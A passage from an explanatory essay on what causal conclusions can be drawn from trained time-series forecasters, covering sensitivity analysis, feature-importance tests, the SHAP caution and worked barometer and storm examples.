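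The noise in Thumm and Chen's simulations is also independent from step to step, so the simulations exclude hidden causes that persist over time. They leave such causes to future work and have not yet compared their simulated systems with real ones.

### What success under change implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what must be true of an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They define an agent as something that observes some variables and chooses a decision to maximise a utility, so a forecaster counts as an agent if its decision is the forecast and its utility is minus the error.

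The changes they consider are local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to one variable, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant. They also allow mixtures, where each of several interventions happens with some probability. Their Theorem 1 concerns tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility.

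The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent issues a storm warning whenever a storm is more likely than not. Someone forces a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts issuing warnings at q = 0.375, the natural probability of a storm must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating the test with the barometer's needle held high and then low would show whether the needle affects storms. If it does not, the agent's decision changes at the same q both times.

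Theorem 2 extends this to nearly optimal agents. Their decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When an agent's shortfall in utility is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to that shortfall. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

These theorems require good decisions under interventions on a set of variables that includes all common causes, even ones the agent cannot observe. Accuracy on passive data does not meet this requirement, because it measures performance in only one environment. The best passive forecaster for system A fails when someone sets X at random. Richens and Everitt note that training data can be enough to learn the joint distribution of two variables but not which one causes the other.

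In these theorems, "learned" means only that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions under many interventions. This doesn't imply that an interpretability method could find a causal graph inside the agent. A lookup table with the right decision for every intervention would also satisfy the premise, and it would contain no such graph.

The phrase "almost all" excludes some causes that matter to forecasters. In Richens and Everitt's example, X changes the variance of Y, but the utility depends only on Y's average. The optimal decision is the same for every value of X, so the link cannot be inferred from it. For the same reason, forecasters trained on squared error miss causes that change only the variance.

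### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers often cannot run an experiment or rule out a hidden common cause. They can then use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

For linear effects, the records of systems A and B give a simple answer. Let s be the share of the variance of X for which the hidden cause accounts. The true effect of X on Y must then lie within

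0.8 ± 0.6·√(s/(1−s))

The 0.8 is the forecaster's slope. The 0.6 is the standard deviation of the forecast error divided by that of X, or √(0.45/1.25). The hidden cause can affect Y with any strength, as long as the result matches the records.

| Share of the variance of X due to the hidden cause | Possible effects of X on Y |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.50 to 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 to 1.40 |
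| 64% | 0 to 1.60 |
| 80% | −0.40 to 2.00 |

A hidden cause that accounts for less than 64% of the variance of X therefore cannot fully explain the dependence between X and Y without the arrow between them. A hidden cause that accounts for exactly 64% would also have to account for all of the variance of Y. One that acts equally strongly on both would need to account for 80% of the variance of each, as Z does in system A.

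An analyst can find this threshold by training one forecaster with X and another without it. Including X lowers the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45, a reduction of 64%. If X has no effect on Y, the share of X's variance due to the hidden cause multiplied by the share of Y's variance due to that cause must equal 64%. When there are other inputs, both shares refer to the variance that those inputs leave unexplained.

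Weak arrows are much easier to explain by a hidden cause. If adding an input lowers the error variance by only 1%, a hidden cause that accounts for 10% of the remaining variance in each series is enough to produce the arrow. More data would make the arrow more statistically significant but would not raise this 10% threshold.

The calculation assumes that both forecasters are close to the best possible, and it does not cover other sources of false arrows, such as measurement error. It also cannot show whether a sufficiently strong hidden cause exists. An analyst can use the recorded variables as a rough comparison and may doubt that an unknown cause is several times as strong as any known one, but that doubt is a judgement about the system. For a barometer, 80% is entirely plausible, because the instrument is built to respond to pressure.

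## What an interpreter can and cannot claim

An analyst who draws an arrow from barometer readings to storms, based on a trained model, could be making at least five different claims. The table lists each claim as it applies to the weather station that does not log the pressure, where the best forecast of the next storm value is 0.8 times the latest barometer reading.

| Claim | Exact wording | Evidence it needs | Usual overstatement |
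|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Raising the barometer input by one unit, with the other inputs unchanged, raises this forecaster's next storm forecast by 0.8. | Clamping at many time steps, over a stated range of values | "The forecaster needs the barometer." |
| Reliance | Shuffling the barometer readings raises this forecaster's squared error on new data from 0.45 to 2.05. | Shuffling on data not used in training, including a joint shuffle with any closely tied inputs | "Nobody can forecast storms well without a barometer." |
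| Prediction | The barometer's past improves the best possible forecast of storms from everything the station records. | Retraining with and without the input, using several strong kinds of model | "Barometer readings influence storms." |
| Direct cause | Setting the reading, with the other recorded variables held fixed, changes the probability distribution of storms an hour later. | Random settings of the barometer, or the prediction claim plus good reasons to rule out hidden common causes and the other sources of false arrows | "The barometer is what brings storms." |
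| Effect size | Setting the reading one unit higher raises the average storm value an hour later by 0.8. | Random settings, or a valid adjustment for common causes | "The effect will be 0.8 everywhere." |

At this station, the hidden pressure makes the response, reliance and prediction claims true, while the direct-cause and effect-size claims are false.

Claims lower in the table need more evidence from outside the model, but they don't imply the claims above them. For example, a model that forecasts the average may not respond to a direct cause that changes only the target's variance. An estimate of one variable's effect on another can also be correct when no direct arrow connects them, if the effect passes through another recorded variable.

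### A response without reliance

A forecaster can respond to an input that does nothing for its accuracy. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an example with two inputs that are always equal and a target Y that is unrelated to both. The model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂

Clamping x₁ one unit higher raises the output by one. But on real data the output is always zero, and the model is exactly as accurate as one that ignores both inputs.

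Permutation importance, the usual test of reliance, shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures how much the error rises. In this example, it gives a false positive. If Y and the inputs each have a variance of 1, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, because x₁ and x₂ no longer cancel. Shuffling the inputs together, which keeps each pair intact, leaves the error at 1.

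Training can produce such a model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of them. Two of the five inputs, x₁ and x₂, were nearly identical and irrelevant to the target. The fitted model explained 99.7% of the variation in the test data, but it included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. Clamping either input would clearly change the model's output, and a graph extracted from the model might well include arrows from both inputs to the target.

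### Reliance without extra information

Even when a forecaster does rely on an input, a better forecaster might not need it. Suppose the station does log the pressure, but someone stops training early, and the forecaster computes

forecast of storm(t) = 0.5·pressure(t−2) + 0.4·reading(t−1)

The best forecast uses the pressure alone. Three ways of removing the information in the barometer readings give three different results:

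| Treatment of the barometer readings | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 0.30 |
| Shuffle them | 0.70 |
| Replace each with a reading from another hour with the same pressure | 0.30 |
| Remove them and train fully on the pressure | 0.25 |

The shuffle shows that this forecaster would do much worse if the barometer broke. But the prediction claim is false, because a forecaster retrained without the barometer predicts storms even better.

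Conditional importance measures how a model's expected error changes when each reading of an input is replaced with one that could have occurred alongside the same other inputs. Ewald and colleagues report that if the error changes, the input carries information about the target that the model's other inputs lack, however poor the model is. A single imperfect forecaster can therefore support the prediction claim, provided its inputs include every recorded variable.

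Generating the replacements is difficult. If pressure is the only other input, an analyst can find other hours with the same pressure, but with 50 series and ten lags, no two hours match. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with several models for generating replacements. Each model makes its own assumptions, and a bad one can produce the same mismatched inputs that make shuffling unreliable.

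Burk and colleagues also distinguish an input's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm and to the process that generated the data. An example of a claim about the algorithm is that networks of a certain type, trained on a certain amount of data, tend to use the barometer. Such a claim requires repeated training, and the recommendations they cite range from 10 to 25 runs on resampled data. (With time series, each run should hold out whole stretches of time, because neighbouring hours are not independent.) A claim about the process requires approximating the best possible forecast, which in practice means trying many kinds of model. They add that even importance to the process does not imply a causal effect.

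How much the error rises also depends on the test. At the station with no pressure log, shuffling the barometer readings raises the error by 1.60, but retraining without them raises it by 0.80. The existing forecaster still uses the shuffled readings, whereas a retrained one learns to forecast without any. An analyst who reports "the importance of the barometer" should therefore say which test produced the number.

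### The warning from SHAP's developers

Scott Lundberg, who created the explanation package SHAP, and four colleagues at Microsoft, including economists, warn against interpreting its output causally. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues) states that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". Their example concerns customers rather than time series, but the same errors occur in forecasting.

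Researchers simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model received eight features, such as discounts and advertising, but not two other variables that affect renewal: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had encountered. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could compare the model's SHAP values with the true effects.

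| Feature | Model's prediction as the feature rises | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More likely to renew | None |
| Discount | Less likely to renew | Small increase |
| Advertising spend | More likely to renew | None |
| State of the economy | More likely to renew | Increase |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more of its bugs and renew more often. Sales staff also give larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Bug reports and discounts therefore help predict renewal, and the finance department could use the model to forecast revenue. But it would be a serious mistake for the engineering department to add bugs to keep customers, because the bugs don't cause the renewals.

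The error about advertising has a different cause. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have recently received an upgrade, and the model has records of both. Given those records, advertising spending adds no information about renewal. The model still uses it because the training method favours simple models, and advertising spending summarises several real causes in one number. So both the prediction claim and the causal claim are false for advertising, whereas only the causal claim is false for bug reports and discounts.

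Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning, which removes the part of the feature and the outcome that the other recorded variables can predict, and then relates what is left. With it, they correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). For discounts, they still estimated a large negative effect because the method could not adjust for customers' unrecorded need, so correcting that estimate requires a different remedy.

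The model estimated the economy's effect correctly because the economy was unrelated to every other cause of renewal, recorded or not. Such independence is rare outside experiments. Even then, the estimate depends on the model's other inputs. Sales calls raised renewal partly by increasing customers' interactions with the company, and the model underestimated the calls' total effect because it attributed much of that effect to interactions.

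Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to adjust for a variable is generally safer doing so. This advice can fail. In the earlier mercury barometer example, room temperature is unrelated to storms, but adjusting for the barometer reading creates a false effect of −0.8. The advice is safer when the analyst knows that the variable is a cause of the feature in question.

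### What a missing arrow shows

A missing arrow in the extracted graph does not show that one variable has no effect on another, because a real cause can be lost at any stage between the system and the graph.

| Stage | Why a real cause may have no arrow |
|---|---|
| Recording | Nobody recorded the cause, or the records skip the steps at which it acts. |
| Best possible forecast | Other inputs carry the same information, a hidden variable cancels the effect, the cause acts within one time step, or it changes only the variance of a target whose average is being forecast. |
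| Training | The window is too short, the data are too few, the cause hardly varied, or a penalty removed a weak or redundant input. |
| Extraction | The method clamps one input at a time and misses a joint effect, keeps only one direction per pair, averages slopes that cancel, or removes weak arrows to keep the graph sparse. |

A more accurate forecaster solves only some of these problems. Ewald and colleagues show that if a model is the best possible under cross-entropy, a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution, then an input with zero conditional importance has no extra information. This does not hold for squared error, even if the model forecasts the average perfectly.

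The extraction stage alone can lose many arrows. On simulated brain scans, the best version of Causal-INSIGHT found 63% of the true arrows, and 23% of the arrows it reported were false. If one in five possible arrows is real, then at those rates a missing arrow lowers the probability of a direct cause from 20% to about 9%. In a graph of 50 series, which has 2,450 possible arrows between different series, the method would miss about 180 direct causes.

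An analyst can check a missing arrow by clamping the input and seeing whether the forecast changes. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* recommends this check for real data, where the true graph is unknown. The paper's third toy forecaster shows that the check conflicts with the paper's definition unless the clamped values stay within the support of the data.

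Even a correctly missing arrow rules out only a direct effect. Pressure, for example, still affects rain through condensation.

A negative claim is most useful when it gives a limit on the size of the effect. For the forecaster, an analyst could write that clamping X anywhere between its 1st and 99th percentiles moved the forecast of Y by less than 0.01. For the real system, the limit has to come from a test with enough data to detect the effect. In the earlier example, where the barometer was set at random 100 times, the standard error was about 0.10, so an estimate near zero would make an effect larger than about 0.2 unlikely but leave smaller effects possible.

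### How authors word their claims

Redden and colleagues say that Causal-INSIGHT does not by itself identify the system graph. However, their title refers to extracting "causal structure", and they call the final output a causal graph and score it against the system graph. They also assume causal sufficiency.

Clamping doesn't require causal sufficiency. Redden and colleagues need that assumption only for their further claim that, under standard Granger-style assumptions, the extracted structure corresponds to causal influence in the real process. Their claim about the model's response is unconditional. The two claims are consistent, but a reader who sees only the title and the scores could easily miss the conditions on the causal claim.

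Scoring against the system graph has a reasonable defence. If a simulation has no hidden causes and the forecaster has learned it well, the model graph should match the system graph. A high score is then evidence that both training and extraction worked, since random arrows would rarely match a large graph.

Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the forecaster or the extraction method could be wrong. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* therefore recommends using forecasters whose dependencies are known, such as a linear VAR with known coefficients. Researchers could go further and deliberately write a false arrow into a forecaster, for example by adding a term equal to 0.8 times the barometer reading, which a good extraction method should report.

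High scores in simulations also do not show whether a new system has hidden common causes. They are evidence that the method recovers causal graphs from systems like those tested. That helps someone choose a method, but it does not establish any particular causal link in an economy or a brain.

Wang and colleagues word their claim more strongly. They write in their abstract that the transformer's gradients "directly recover the underlying causal graph". The abstract mentions "standard identifiability conditions", but they discuss hidden variables only in the body of the paper. A title closer to the theorem would be "Accurate forecasters reveal lagged causes when nothing relevant is hidden".

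Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the type of evidence behind it. They write about language models, and use Judea Pearl's three-level ladder of causal questions:

- Associational questions ask whether two things occur together.
- Interventional questions ask whether changing one thing changes another.
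- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened on one particular occasion if something had been different.

If a researcher can predict from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse a request, that activity contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the result may not hold for new kinds of request.

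Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified each claim and the method behind it, with human oversight. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level of the ladder than the method supported. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

The figure is uncertain, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. When seven language models repeated the classification, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement on the strength of the wording fell below the preset threshold. The study also ignored hedges such as "may", and it measured how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

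The study's coding rules classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of the paper lists "X encodes Y" as an associational one. A researcher who followed the checklist could therefore use wording that counts as an overstatement by two levels under the coding rules. Stating the measurement itself avoids the need to agree on what "encodes" means.

An analyst studying a forecasting model has to apply the ladder of causation twice, once to the model and once to the real system. Clamping gives interventional evidence about the model but at most associational evidence about the atmosphere. Tull and colleagues suggest labelling each explanation as being about the model or about the world. They imagine a model that correctly estimates a person's risk of a stroke within five years at 15%. Even if an explanation lists exercise habits as important to the prediction, the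 person still doesn't know whether changing those habits would lower the risk.

### A model report on one arrow

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they measured, what kind of evidence it provides, which alternatives remain, what they varied and where the result applies. The report below covers these points for the arrow from barometer to storm. The errors follow from the station's equations, and the other details are invented.

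> When we set the latest barometer reading to values from −2 to 2 at 500 different hours and left the other inputs unchanged, each extra unit raised the forecaster's storm value for the next hour by 0.8. Five retrained copies gave slopes between 0.78 and 0.82. On 10,000 hours held out from training, the squared error was 0.45, and it rose to 2.05 when we shuffled the readings. The best of three kinds of model trained without the readings had an error of 1.25, so the readings carry information about the next hour's storms that the past storm records do not. These results do not show that the readings affect storms, because pressure, which the station does not log, could affect both. A hidden cause that acted equally strongly on both would have to account for 80% of the variance of each to explain the whole dependence. Pressure could plausibly do this, because barometers respond to it by design.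 The forecaster is suitable for storm warnings at this station while the barometer works normally, but we have not tested it at other stations or after anyone has adjusted the needle. Logging the pressure would show whether the readings add any information beyond it. Setting the needle at random for 100 hours would test whether the readings affect storms.

Even a short caption can distinguish what the model uses from what causes storms: "The forecasting model uses barometer readings to predict storms an hour ahead. We have not tested whether the readings affect storms."
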